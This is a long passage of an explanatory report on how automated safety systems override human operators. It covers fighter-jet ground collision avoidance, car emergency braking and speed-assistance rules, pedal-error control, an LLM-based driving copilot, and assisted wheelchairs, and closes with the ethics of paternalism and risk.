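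Lyons recalled in Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust* that pilots did not like the idea at first but came to appreciate it. He also said the system "does not interfere very often", which is encouraging but is not a rate of false interventions.

### Other aircraft

The F-35 received Auto GCAS in 2019, about seven years ahead of the original plan. The US Navy took longer to adopt it. Its F/A-18 fighters already had a system that tells pilots which way to roll and when to pull up, and the Naval Safety Center credited that system with a statistically significant drop in ground collisions. The Navy considered automating it but decided the cost was not justified, because its newer F/A-18s had not had a ground collision since 2004. In September 2026, however, Aviation Week reported that the Navy would start fitting these jets with Auto GCAS after all. Israel is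 also about to install it on its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

Aircraft that cannot pull 5 g need other ways to avoid the ground. NASA fitted a small drone with a system that could recover straight ahead, to the left or to the right. Of 52 valid automatic recoveries, 50 were turns. The drone had no unwanted recoveries with all three options available, but it had several very disruptive ones when the testers disabled the turns. A system with only one recovery maneuver must act just before that maneuver would no longer work, even if a pilot could still turn away.

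LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, reach a similar conclusion for light aircraft, whose autopilots generally pull less than 2 g. In 53 flights, their experimental system caused few unwanted recoveries and avoided the terrain in re-creations of real accidents, but the tests also revealed critical deficiencies in the software. Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today (2018) that they had no near-term plans for such a system for airliners.

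Other aircraft are harder to avoid than the ground because they move and do not appear on a map. Auto GCAS's developers have built a companion system in which aircraft exchange their positions, speeds and altitudes and swerve at the last moment if they are about to collide. FlightGlobal's *"Very different" version of civil system provides last-minute automatic avoidance* reports that 343 of 586 attempted simulated collision runs were successful in early tests. A run can fail because the aircraft do not meet as planned, so the unsuccessful runs were not necessarily failures of the system.

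The developers then combined protection against both kinds of collision in one system and tested it successfully in 2017. The Air Force Research Laboratory later described it as ready except for the lack of a fast, encrypted data link suitable for operational use. The Pentagon projects that the combined system would save 18 F-16s and F-35s and eight pilots by 2040.

### Why pilots accept a late takeover

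The racing drivers felt less in control with a last-resort filter, but fighter pilots have come to accept one. The reasons pilots accept it are partly conjecture, because no experiment has compared late takeover with earlier, gentler correction among fighter pilots.

The best-supported explanation is that Auto GCAS rarely interferes with an attentive pilot, which the test pilots named as their main reason for trusting it. The last-resort racing filter changed drivers' commands 20 percent of the time. By contrast, Auto GCAS made 10 confirmed saves in its first six years on a fleet of more than 600 aircraft. It may have intervened on other occasions, but most pilots have probably never needed it.

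Differences in the operators' skill may explain the difference in frequency. A trained pilot who can see the ground starts to pull up before the system would act. Many of the racing drivers were amateurs who did not recognize the danger until the filter had taken over. If so, expert racing drivers should mind a last-resort filter much less. Researchers could test this in the same simulator.

The stakes and the operator's condition probably matter as well. A crash in a simulator wastes a few seconds, while a pilot who flies into the ground usually dies. An unconscious pilot has no sense of control to lose, and a disoriented pilot may welcome the system taking over.

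The earlier, gentler correction that the racing drivers preferred would probably annoy fighter pilots. A pilot flying through a valley at 200 feet is close to the ground for minutes at a time, and a filter that limited how quickly the aircraft could approach the terrain might correct the pilot constantly. In *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, Altunkaya and Özkol (2025) try to avoid these unwanted interventions while still protecting the aircraft by adjusting such a filter to the flight conditions.

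## Cars: emergency braking, speed limiting and pedal errors

Nearly every new car has automatic emergency braking, a last-resort system much like the F-16's that does nothing until a collision is close, then applies the brakes. One newer assistant responds to speeding, and another responds when the driver presses the wrong pedal. Lawmakers have made different decisions for different systems about whether the driver can refuse their help.

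| Assistant | Trigger | What it does | How the driver can insist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | an imminent collision | brakes | under UN rules, by steering or flooring the accelerator |
| Speed assistance (EU) | driving above the speed limit | warns, pushes back on the pedal or reduces power | by ignoring the warning or pressing harder |
| Pedal-error control | a hard press from standstill with an obstacle close by | limits acceleration | a full press is not enough |
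| Limiter for repeat offenders (some US states) | reaching the speed limit | stops the car going faster | rarely or never |

### Braking before the driver can swerve

Emergency braking relies on the time to collision, the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. A car 38 m from a wall and moving toward it at 20 m/s has 1.9 seconds. The system typically sounds a warning first, then brakes when the time falls below a threshold.

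The time to collision at which emergency braking starts has to rise with speed. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² must start braking at least v/16 seconds before it would hit a stationary obstacle, where v is its speed in meters per second. Swerving 2 m sideways at 5 m/s², by contrast, takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed.

| Speed | Latest moment to brake | Latest moment to swerve |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.5 s before impact | 0.9 s |
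| 50 km/h | 0.9 s | 0.9 s |
| 80 km/h | 1.4 s | 0.9 s |
| 100 km/h | 1.7 s | 0.9 s |

In town, an emergency braking system can wait until swerving is no longer possible, so it rarely interrupts a driver who plans to avoid the obstacle. At 100 km/h, it must brake 0.8 seconds before a driver would need to start swerving, so some of its interventions are false ones, in which the driver was about to steer around the obstacle.

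Honda, Nissan and others raised this objection to the US rule, FMVSS 127, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in May 2024. The rule, set out in NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, requires a car to avoid touching a vehicle ahead in track tests at up to 100 km/h. It also requires the car to avoid pedestrians, including in the dark.

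Volkswagen and Toyota asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, so that the brakes could act later and on better evidence. NHTSA (2024) refused that November. It calculated that allowing such contact with pedestrians would each year cause an additional 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate injuries, three serious injuries and one death. NHTSA did not subtract any injuries that later braking might prevent by reducing false alarms, because nobody had data on those injuries.

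NHTSA conceded one point, that in a test where a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car, the permitted variations in position could together leave a narrow car only 0.15 seconds to react. It changed the test to give the car more time.

### Who can interrupt the brakes

UN Regulation 152, published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), applies in Europe and many other countries. It lets the driver override the emergency braking system at any time "through a conscious action", such as steering or pressing the accelerator to the floor. Carmakers may also fit an off switch, provided that it takes at least two deliberate actions to use and the system comes back on at the next start.

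Countries are still revising the details. In 2025 France submitted a paper on false activation and driver intervention, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 152*. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026) describes a 2026 proposal that would also require at least two deliberate actions in cars where switching off stability control disables emergency braking.

The US rule bans any control whose only purpose is to switch off emergency braking. The car may switch the system off automatically, for example when towing a trailer or fitted with a snowplow, but it must normally come back on at the next start. The rule does not prescribe when or how hard the car brakes, as long as it passes the tests. This appears to let carmakers decide whether steering or accelerating cancels the braking.

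NHTSA makes an exception for police cars, which may have an off switch because officers sometimes hit a suspect's car on purpose to stop it, or drive in tight formation. Other drivers with unusual needs must rely on the car to detect the situation. Carmakers gave the example of a kayak on the roof that juts out in front of the sensors. NHTSA answered that a well-designed system would detect the kayak and switch itself off.

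Volkswagen offered data on how drivers in Europe use the switch that turns off emergency braking. The data covered more than 30,000 cars and over 12 million trips. In 0.2 percent of the cars, drivers switched off emergency braking more than ten times. They switched it off on fewer than 0.005 percent of all trips, or about 600. NHTSA replied that American roads and drivers are different. That is possible, but the agency offered no evidence that Americans would use the switch much more. Judging by these figures, a switch that resets each time the car starts probably reduces safety only slightly, although the figures come from a company that wanted the switch.

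### Crashes prevented and false braking

The evidence that emergency braking prevents crashes is strong. The May 2024 rule cites estimates by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, that emergency braking halves crashes into the vehicle ahead and reduces pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27 percent. In January 2025, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers pool their data with NHTSA, published a larger study. It found that emergency braking reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 46 percent for cars of model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52 percent for those of 2021 to 2023. The study found a reduction of only 9 percent in crashes with pedestrians and other people outside vehicles.

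The IIHS study found that the systems had no benefit for pedestrians on unlit roads at night, yet 77 percent of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. FMVSS 127 therefore includes tests in darkness.

There is no comparable figure for false braking. NHTSA accepts that it happens in current cars, and both the agency and carmakers have used recalls to fix it. The rule includes two tests for it, in which the car must drive over a steel plate and between parked cars without braking hard. These tests cover only a tiny share of the things that might trigger false braking.

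Carmakers warned that stricter tests would make false braking more common, and that a driver following close behind could not react in time. Neither the carmakers nor NHTSA had data to show whether false braking would increase, and NHTSA assumed in its calculations that the rate would stay the same. It estimated that the rule's benefits would be 17 to 21 times its costs, so false braking would have to become far more harmful to outweigh the benefits. That is a reasonable argument for the rule as a whole, but it doesn't help decide whether cars should brake slightly earlier or slightly later.

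### A later deadline

FMVSS 127 is due to apply to most new cars from September 1, 2029. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, challenged it in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the 2029 deadline to September 1, 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites early tests of 2025 models, which had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false braking. The 2029 deadline remains the law at the end of 2026 because the extension is only a proposal, despite the announcement's title.

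Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the change "an unnecessary delay" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). In 2024, NHTSA had considered 2029 a practical deadline. One car priced below average had already come close to passing every test. In IIHS tests at 70 km/h, the share of models that avoided a stationary car in every run had risen from 10 to 56 percent in a year.

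New cars would still have emergency braking during the delay. Carmakers have fulfilled a voluntary promise to fit it to nearly all US vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). But that promise covers much lower speeds than the rule does.

### Speed assistance that the driver can ignore

Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has needed intelligent speed assistance, which compares the car's speed with the local limit. EU Regulation 2019/2144 and a more detailed regulation from 2021 let carmakers choose among four kinds of feedback:

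- a warning light followed by a sound;
- a warning light followed by a vibration;
- an accelerator pedal that pushes back against the driver's foot;
- an automatic, gradual reduction in speed.

The first two are advice and the other two are soft limits, like those on a Boeing 777. The law forbids a hard limit, because the system must not affect the driver's ability to exceed the speed it prompts. Drivers must also be able to switch the system off, but it comes back on each time they start the car.

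One good reason to leave the driver in charge is that the car often gets the speed limit wrong. It reads road signs with a camera, looks up limits on a map, or both. A camera on a motorway may pick up a 50 km/h sign meant for an exit, and a map may not include last week's roadworks. To be approved, a system must identify the limit correctly over at least 90 percent of the distance in a road test.

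Even a system that is right 90 percent of the time can give many false warnings. Suppose that over 100 km a driver exceeds the real limit for 5 km, and for another 5 km stays within the real limit but exceeds a lower one that the car has detected by mistake. Half of the warnings are then false, and the driver may learn to ignore all of them. The same errors would be more serious if the system enforced the limit, since a car that slowed from 110 to 50 km/h on a motorway could cause a crash.

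Letting drivers override a speed limiter reduces its safety benefit, however. In 2005, Oliver Carsten and Fergus Tate estimated that a system that only warned every British driver would prevent 18 percent of fatal accidents, while one that no driver could override would prevent 37 percent. These were model forecasts, not results from real roads, but they suggest that a hard limit with accurate data might save about twice as many lives as warnings alone.

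Trials have shown that soft limits work for many drivers. In Lund, Sweden, researchers fitted 284 vehicles with an accelerator that pushed back at the speed limit but yielded to a harder press. Drivers kept to the limits much better, and their journeys took no longer. In a British trial, 79 people each drove a car with an overridable limiter for about six months, with the limiter active for the middle four. It sharply reduced speeding, but the drivers most inclined to speed were the most likely to override it.

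New York City tested a stronger system on its own fleet, and drivers could press a button to exceed the limit for a short time. The US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center found in 2024 that the time drivers spent more than 11 miles per hour over the limit fell by 64 percent. City employees driving city vehicles have more reason to comply than private drivers do. None of these three trials shows how often private owners switch off the EU system. Volkswagen's figures for emergency braking are a poor guide, because a speed warning interrupts ordinary driving much more often than emergency braking does.

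### When a hard press is a mistake

Unlike a speed warning, which is designed for drivers who press the accelerator on purpose, pedal-error control is designed for drivers who try to brake, hit the accelerator by mistake and press harder when the car surges forward.

UN Regulation 175, in force since 2025, sets a standard for systems that counter pedal errors, and Japan will require them in new automatic passenger cars from September 2028. Most new cars sold in Japan already have one. In the main test, the tester presses the accelerator all the way down while the car is standing 1 to 1.5 m from an obstacle. The car must either avoid the obstacle or hit it at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30 percent slower than it would have without the system.

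A car that accelerates at 3 m/s² over 1.5 m reaches 10.8 km/h. A 30 percent reduction lowers this to 7.6 km/h and roughly halves the impact energy. The standard therefore permits a low-speed collision, but not one in which the car breaks through a shop window.

The system cannot observe the driver's intent, so it infers a mistake from a hard press on the accelerator and an obstacle directly in the car's path. Suppose that in a million starts facing a wall, drivers floor the accelerator by mistake ten times and deliberately once. A full press is then a mistake 91 percent of the time. On an open road, drivers might also floor it by mistake ten times in a million starts, but do so deliberately 10,000 times to join fast traffic. A full press is then a mistake 0.1 percent of the time.

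When a car is facing a wall, hard acceleration is probably a mistake because, in Milli and colleagues' terms, it fits none of the preferences a driver is likely to have. Without an obstacle, the system needs other clues. In 2020, Toyota introduced an optional function in Japan that limits sudden acceleration even when the road ahead is clear. To design it, the company compared pedal data from real accidents with data from ordinary driving. The function does not intervene if the driver is signaling a turn or has just released the brake, because a hard press of the accelerator is then more likely to be deliberate.

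The guess can be wrong in several ways:

- **The obstacle is not solid.** Sensors may detect tall grass, a plastic curtain at a car wash or a steep ramp that the car needs power to climb.
- **The driver means to hit it.** A driver trapped on a railway crossing may need to break through the barrier before a train arrives. Another may need to push past an attacker's car.
- **The mistake does not fit the pattern.** A driver may press the wrong pedal while the car is already moving.

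In 2019, an 87-year-old man sped through a crossing in Tokyo's Ikebukuro district and killed a woman and her three-year-old daughter. He insisted that his car had malfunctioned, but a court found in 2021 that he had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. A system that works only when a car starts from a standstill would not have stopped him, because his car was already moving.

The case also shows why a soft limit works badly for pedal errors. A driver who believes their foot is on the brake will press harder when the car does not slow down. Pressing harder on the accelerator overrides a speed limiter, and flooring it is one way to override emergency braking under Regulation 152. A driver who has mixed up the pedals could therefore cancel the emergency braking that would have saved them. The test for Regulation 175 uses a full press of the accelerator, so a car that treated this as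 an immediate override would fail.

A better way to override the block would be an action a confused driver is unlikely to take, such as releasing the accelerator, touching the brake and then pressing the accelerator again. This takes a second or two, which is acceptable in a parking lot, where a wrongly blocked driver usually loses only a moment, but could be too long on a railway crossing.

### Limiters for repeat offenders

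Some US states are removing or restricting the override for drivers with a record of dangerous speeding. A Virginia law that took effect in July 2026 lets courts order a speed limiter instead of suspending the license of someone convicted of reckless driving at very high speed. From 2029, Washington State will require limiters for some drivers who want to drive again after a suspension, but will allow them a few overrides each month. Its law commemorates four people killed near Seattle in 2024 by a driver going 112 miles per hour.

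These devices use much the same information as European speed assistance, but whether the driver or the device has final control depends on the driver's past conduct rather than the present danger.

Supporters compare the limiter with license suspension, the usual alternative. By a common estimate, about three quarters of suspended drivers keep driving. A limiter lets drivers get to work legally and makes speeding physically harder. In the British trial, the drivers who most needed a limiter were the most likely to override it, which also helps the supporters' case.

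Ignition interlocks, which stop a car from starting if the driver has been drinking, are a useful precedent for speed limiters. A 2011 review by Randy Elder and colleagues found that interlocks reduced repeat arrests by a median of 67 percent while installed, but the benefit disappeared after they were removed. If speed limiters work the same way, they will restrain drivers only while installed.

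Opponents object that the driver usually pays for the limiter and that the device tracks where the car goes. Other members of the household may have to drive the limited car, while the offender can borrow one without a limiter. One version of a New York bill would impose limiters after 16 speed-camera tickets in a year. This could be unfair to owners, because cameras identify the car and an owner may lose the override because of someone else's driving.

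Wrong speed limits are the strongest objection to a limiter with no override. A European driver whose car misreads a motorway limit as 50 km/h can override the limiter by pressing the accelerator, but an offender whose limiter has no override cannot. Allowing a few overrides a month would cover rare emergencies, but not a map that is wrong on the driver's daily route. A limiter set somewhat above the posted limit would handle small errors, and one that capped the car at 80 mph everywhere would need no map. That cap would have prevented the speed in the Washington crash, but it would not stop a driver from doing 60 mph past a school.

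### A model that weighs two plans

The systems described so far use a few simple signals, whereas *SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025) uses a general-purpose AI model to infer what the driver is trying to do. The simulated car has a self-driving program, and the driver can intervene at any time by steering, braking or accelerating. The model then decides whether to follow the driver's plan or the program's.

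1. A program turns the numbers into words. It labels the self-driving program's planned path "stop", "turn", "drive forward" or "slow down", and describes the driver's braking as anything from "light" to "maximum".
2. The model, OpenAI's o3, receives this description, the car's speed, notes on the driver's attention and three camera images taken half a second apart.
3. It describes the scene and infers why the driver intervened.
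4. It chooses the driver's plan, the program's plan or a combination of the two, and simpler software carries out the choice.

In one scenario, the driver brakes hard and glances left while the self-driving program plans to continue at 20 miles per hour. The model detects an approaching fire truck, infers that the driver wants to let it pass, and stops the car. In another, the driver steers across a solid yellow line to avoid an open car door while traffic is approaching. The model treats briefly crossing the line as acceptable and combines the driver's plan with the program's into a safer path past the door.

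Nguyen and colleagues tested these choices with a simulated driver whose plan was right 75, 50 or 25 percent of the time. The model accepted every correct plan. When the driver was right half the time, the model chose correctly in 93 percent of cases, and 88 percent of the plans it accepted were correct. Fixed rules written by another model were right only about 60 percent of the time, partly because they never allowed the car to cross a solid line.

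The paper's results for the least reliable driver are inconsistent. It reports that the model was 90 percent accurate and that 80 percent of the plans it accepted were correct. If the model accepted every correct plan and erred only by accepting bad ones, 90 percent accuracy would mean it accepted 10 bad plans for every 25 good ones, so only 71 percent of accepted plans would be correct. With either percentage, the model was more likely to accept a bad driver's plan than to overrule a good driver's.

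The researchers also showed 40 scenarios to 38 people, who agreed with the model's plan 92 percent of the time and found it unacceptable in about 5 percent of cases. The participants were young, had three years' driving experience on average, and judged the plans from still images and text. They may feel differently when a car overrides them.

In a second use of the system, the car signals for human help when its self-driving program is uncertain. It measures this uncertainty by how much the program's possible paths differ from each other and how much they change from one moment to the next. Across 180 difficult simulated scenarios, adding human help reduced the collision rate from 46 to 39 percent and raised the average share of the route completed from 66 to 74 percent. These figures compare the program with human help to the program alone, so they don't show whether the combination drives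 better than a person would.

No one has yet driven with SAFe-Copilot in real time, and it does not check that the plan it selects is safe. The time a large model takes to reason is another obstacle. A simulator can pause during that time, but a real car at 20 m/s covers 60 m in three seconds, more than twice its braking distance. An assistant like this could help choose a route around roadworks, but the car would still need ordinary emergency braking for a child who runs into the road.

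## Powered wheelchairs and the user's right to take risks

People who drive powered wheelchairs mostly risk their own bodies, and the chair may be their only way to get around without help. An assistant that blocks their commands can therefore take away a good deal of their independence. But it can also let people drive who otherwise could not, because care homes often refuse powered chairs to residents who might crash them.

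About 65 percent of older people in Canadian institutions have cognitive impairments, according to *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments* (How, Wang and Mihailidis, 2013). These impairments can weaken attention, planning and impulse control. Many institutions have barred powered wheelchairs entirely for fear of accidents, and others screen residents before letting them use one. A resident who fails the screening and is too weak to move a manual chair has to wait for someone to push it.

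The fear that a powered wheelchair will hurt someone is reasonable. *Mechatronic Anti-Collision System for Electric Wheelchairs Based on 2D LiDAR Laser Scan* notes that a wheelchair can break an elderly bystander's hip, with complications that may be fatal. But an assistant can reduce the danger enough to let some people drive. Viswanathan, Zambalde and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent wheelchair control strategies for older adults with cognitive impairment*, describe an earlier trial with five people who had cerebral palsy or brain injuries and could not drive a powered chair independently. All five could drive one that gently pulled them back towards a chosen path.

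### Stopping, steering away and blending

The simplest assistant stops the chair before it hits something. One version, by How and colleagues, uses a camera that measures distance. If an obstacle is too close ahead, to the left or to the right, the chair cannot move in that direction. After about two seconds at a standstill, a recorded voice suggests which way to turn. Two older adults with cognitive impairments completed a trial. With the system, they had fewer collisions and found driving less demanding, but they did not finish the course any faster.

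LUCI, a commercial add-on, also slows or stops the chair. It divides the surroundings into eight zones and updates the highest permitted command in each zone ten times a second. In *A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving*, Loke, Goh and colleagues added REACT, a program that steers away from obstacles without guessing where the user is going. When LUCI would slow the chair substantially, REACT compares 21 directions within 60 degrees of the user's and picks the one that best combines safety with closeness to the user's command.

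A third kind of assistant blends the user's command with a safe path. *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle* (Jiang, Warnell and Stone, 2021) compared two ways of doing this. One of them, command blending, gives the user's steering less weight when it looks unsafe, which can leave the user with almost no control in a cluttered doorway.

Goal blending treats the joystick as pointing to a spot 2 m away. If that spot is inside an obstacle, the program moves the spot into free space and plans a path there. The user can always change where the chair is heading, while the program controls the motors.

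Twenty students tried command blending and goal blending in a simulator, following a marked path through a doorway. The two methods performed about equally well when the doorway was clear. When two people stood near it, users had to back up 2.29 times on average with command blending and 0.12 times with goal blending. Users still had to steer often, so the result may not apply to people who tire quickly or have a tremor.

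### Pulling up to a table

A person who wants to eat at a table has to drive straight at it, which looks like a collision course. The designs respond differently:

| Design | Response to a user driving at a table |
|---|---|
| Stopping | halts short of it |
| Steering away | turns aside |
| Command blending | gives the user less control as the table gets closer |
| Goal blending | aims for free space in front of the table |

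Jiang and colleagues tested only doorways, so the last two rows are inferences from how the methods work. Goal blending should bring the chair close to the table, but it would not let the user touch the table on purpose.

One solution is to give the assistant the user's destination. In Viswanathan and colleagues' study, the chair normally stopped 30 cm from an obstacle, which is too far from a table to eat comfortably. If the table was the destination, the user could then move forward very slowly. The steering assistant also slowed down near a destination instead of turning away. This was possible because the researchers had set the task and knew the destination. With an ordinary chair, the user would have to enter the destination or the software would have to infer it.

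LUCI works without being given a destination. A guide in Mobility Management (2021) explains that it ignores obstacles above the chair's base, so the chair can roll under a table. As a result, it will not protect the user's hands or knees from the tabletop.

Users also make contact on purpose when they push a door open with the footplate or press the chair against a surface to transfer safely. For these cases, LUCI has an override button that suspends its protection for 20 seconds. The guide in Mobility Management encourages people to use the button, so that "the user always wins in a disagreement with LUCI".

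The override also turns off protection against drop-offs such as curbs. At a walking speed of 1 m/s, the chair could travel 20 m before the protection returned. A user who turned on the override only to push open a door could drive off a step on the other side. An override that allowed contact with the door but still guarded against drop-offs would be safer.

The manufacturer's figures for LUCI suggest that users need some kind of override. Mobility Management reports a false-positive rate of about 4 percent but does not explain what it is a percentage of. In Mobility Management's *Collision Avoidance Test* (2021), LUCI always slowed the chair before a detected stationary object but stopped it completely before contact only about 95 percent of the time.

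### What ten care-home residents preferred

Viswanathan and colleagues asked ten residents of three Canadian care homes to compare different levels of control. The residents were 62 to 98 years old and had mild to moderate cognitive impairment. Three already used a powered chair, and five had been refused one.

The chair only appeared to be intelligent. A researcher with a wireless joystick overrode the resident's commands according to one of three sets of rules:

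- **Stopping:** the chair slowed within 60 cm of an obstacle and stopped at 30 cm.
- **Steering away:** the chair turned away from obstacles without slowing down.
- **Automatic:** the chair did all the driving, but the resident could stop it.

Each resident tried all three options (stopping, steering away and automatic driving) in five tasks: using an elevator, pulling up to a table, parking backwards, driving along a hallway and getting through an obstacle course. They ranked the options after each task, which gave 50 rankings. They preferred steering away to stopping in 28 rankings and the reverse in nine. They preferred steering away to automatic driving in 26 and the reverse in 17. Both differences were statistically significant. They preferred automatic driving to stopping in 26 and the reverse in 18, but this difference was not statistically significant.

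Residents seemed willing to give up some control over direction to keep moving. When the wheelchair stopped, they had to find a way around the obstacle themselves, and one complained that "it takes hours to get in here". In the hallway, however, half preferred automatic driving to steering away, and only a fifth preferred steering away. At the table, automatic driving made some residents so anxious that they waved their hands or shouted "stop!" With only ten people, none of the differences within a single task was significant.

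Several residents wanted the chair to take over in particular circumstances. A man with Parkinson's disease wanted automatic driving in crowds and when his symptoms made it hard to move. One woman wanted automatic driving when she was tired or sore, and another wanted the chair to take her uphill to see a friend. A third wanted automatic driving "all the time", but a fourth, who often fell asleep in automatic mode, worried that she would forget how to drive.

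Others objected to being overruled. One woman admitted that her judgment was not always good but wanted the chair to go where she chose "even if it was the wrong thing", as long as it did not hurt anyone. A man with poor eyesight valued the chair's better depth perception but disliked its directions because "sometimes I would like to go my own way".

The study did not include unassisted driving, which the researchers considered too dangerous for many of the residents. It therefore cannot show how many would have preferred no help. The most experienced driver said he would not use the system because it "made no difference" to his driving.

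### Trials in 2025 and 2026

In *CoNav Chair*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a wheelchair that blends the user's intended path with a planned route. The chair gives the user's path more weight the more often they move the joystick. Twenty-one people without disabilities drove through a corridor with obstacles, twice in each mode.

| | Manual | Automatic | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total collisions | 27 | 158 | 18 |
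| Average time | 92 s | 73 s | 73 s |
| Joystick use | 61% | not used | 14% |

Shared control was clearly safer than this automatic program, which hit obstacles almost four times per run. The evidence that shared control was safer than manual driving is weak, because the difference was not significant. Everyone also drove manually first and with shared control last, so practice may explain some of the improvement in collisions and time.

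In Loke and colleagues' 2026 trial, four people who used powered wheelchairs in daily life drove in a busy rehabilitation hospital without help, with LUCI, and with LUCI and REACT together. Three completed all the sessions. The table gives their safety incidents, which include collisions, drop-offs and emergency stops by the researchers.

| User | No help | LUCI | LUCI and REACT |
|---|---|---|---|
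| man with ALS, using a joystick | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| man with a spinal cord injury, steering by breath | 16 | 9 | 3 |
| man with cerebral palsy and impaired vision, using a joystick | 33 | 4 | 7 |

The man with ALS, a disease that weakens the muscles, was already a skilled driver and had little to gain. The man with cerebral palsy gained the most. He rated his performance and confidence highest with REACT, but said he would do the tasks least often with it. He later preferred a gentler setting. Loke and colleagues suggest that sudden changes of direction disoriented him because of his poor eyesight.

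This man and the fourth participant also chose to drive on a van ramp, which their caregivers normally did for them. Both said they were confident enough to do so only with assistance. The trial had only four participants, and one of its researchers works for LUCI's manufacturer, so it cannot show how common such gains are. But it does show that limiting users' commands can lead them to attempt more.

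### The dignity of risk

Robert Perske, who ran an association for people with intellectual disabilities in Omaha, argued in *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (1972) that protecting people from every danger can harm them. The title uses the usual term of the time. In Sweden, he had seen youth clubs take members to an unfamiliar part of Stockholm and leave them to find their own way home. He had also met a foreman who taught deaf workers to watch their lathes closely, because they could not hear a machine about to break.

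Perske argues that removing all risk damages people's dignity, holds back their development and lowers them in the eyes of others. He warns of a "dehumanizing indignity in safety" and wants everyone to have a "fair and prudent share" of normal risk, suited to their abilities.

The argument is based on examples rather than accident figures, and it leaves open how much risk is prudent. But it is useful to compare a person's risks with those that other people normally take. People who walk sometimes bump into door frames and are still allowed to walk. A care home that requires a wheelchair user never to touch a wall applies a stricter standard.

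### Soft and hard paternalism

Philosophers who write about paternalism also ask whether the person really chose the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses John Stuart Mill's example of someone about to cross a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him because he speaks another language, a soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist would let him, while a hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway.

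The philosopher Joel Feinberg defended soft paternalism. *Mill versus Paternalism* quotes him as saying that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only if their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or if it needs to intervene temporarily to find out whether it is. Feinberg was writing about the law, but a similar question arises whenever the user of an assisted wheelchair drives towards danger.

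A user who has a muscle spasm or does not see a step has not chosen the danger, just as a driver who presses the wrong pedal has not chosen to accelerate. Soft paternalism allows the chair to block such commands, or to stop briefly, name the obstacle and let the user continue if they repeat the command. But repeating a command is not always good evidence of a choice, because a spasm can push the joystick twice and a person with dementia may forget the warning before pushing again.

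Cognitive impairment does not by itself make a choice involuntary. The woman who doubted her judgment still had a clear view about when the chair should obey her. People can also choose in advance to be overridden, as the man with Parkinson's disease did for his bad days. He still wanted to be able to change the destination, so his earlier request did not justify ignoring his later commands.

Hard paternalists argue that if we can prevent people from harming themselves, we have no reason not to. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, gives two liberal replies: that allowing such interference does more harm than good in the long run, and that the interference violates a right of autonomy whatever its results.

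### Harm to others and the end of choice

The best reply to someone who claims a right to take risks starts with the fact that other people may get hurt. Preventing that is not paternalism, so even someone who rejects all paternalism can accept a chair that slows down or stops near a frail neighbor. This justifies blocking collisions with people, but not with every wall and table. The man with Parkinson's disease suggested that the chair might even need to hit a box to avoid a person.

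Some choices end all later ones. A fall down a flight of stairs can kill a wheelchair user, so anyone who values the user's freedom has a reason to prevent it. *Mill versus Paternalism* summarizes the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's view that restrictions may be justified if they make a person better able to lead a rationally ordered life, which supports this argument. A soft paternalist can answer that people have the right to make decisions about their own lives, even decisions that kill them.

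The second part also justifies too much if a tiny risk of death is enough to justify blocking the user, because almost any trip carries some risk. A chair that never left the bedroom would protect its user's future choices but leave very few to make. The copilot that hovered to keep its pilot's options open had a similar problem. The argument is strongest when death or severe injury is likely, as at the top of a staircase.

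Applied to a wheelchair, these principles give different answers:

| What the user is about to do | Perske's normal risk | Soft paternalism | Soft, but protecting later choice | Hard paternalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brush a door frame they have not noticed | allow | may block | may block | may block |
| press against a bed to transfer safely | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| try a steep ramp they have seen | allow if within their ability | allow | allow unless death is likely | may block |
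| drive off a stair they have not noticed | may block | may block | may block | may block |
| knowingly drive down a staircase | may block | allow | may block | may block |
| drive into another person | may block | may block | may block | may block |

The first row shows a weakness in soft paternalism as a guide for designers. Nobody chooses an unexpected bump, so soft paternalism permits the chair to prevent every one, and its user may never learn to judge the width of a doorway. Perske's argument gives a reason to allow some harmless bumps. How and colleagues describe a trial in which trainers reduced a chair's help as four children with cerebral palsy improved. Three of the four learned at least three independent driving skills.

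The table is also based on the assumption that the user would otherwise have a chair that obeys every command. Even a chair with hard limits could give more freedom to the five residents who had been refused a powered chair, but the limits would only reduce the freedom of the experienced driver in the same study. A care home that fitted hard limits to every chair would therefore help some residents but restrict others who already drive safely.
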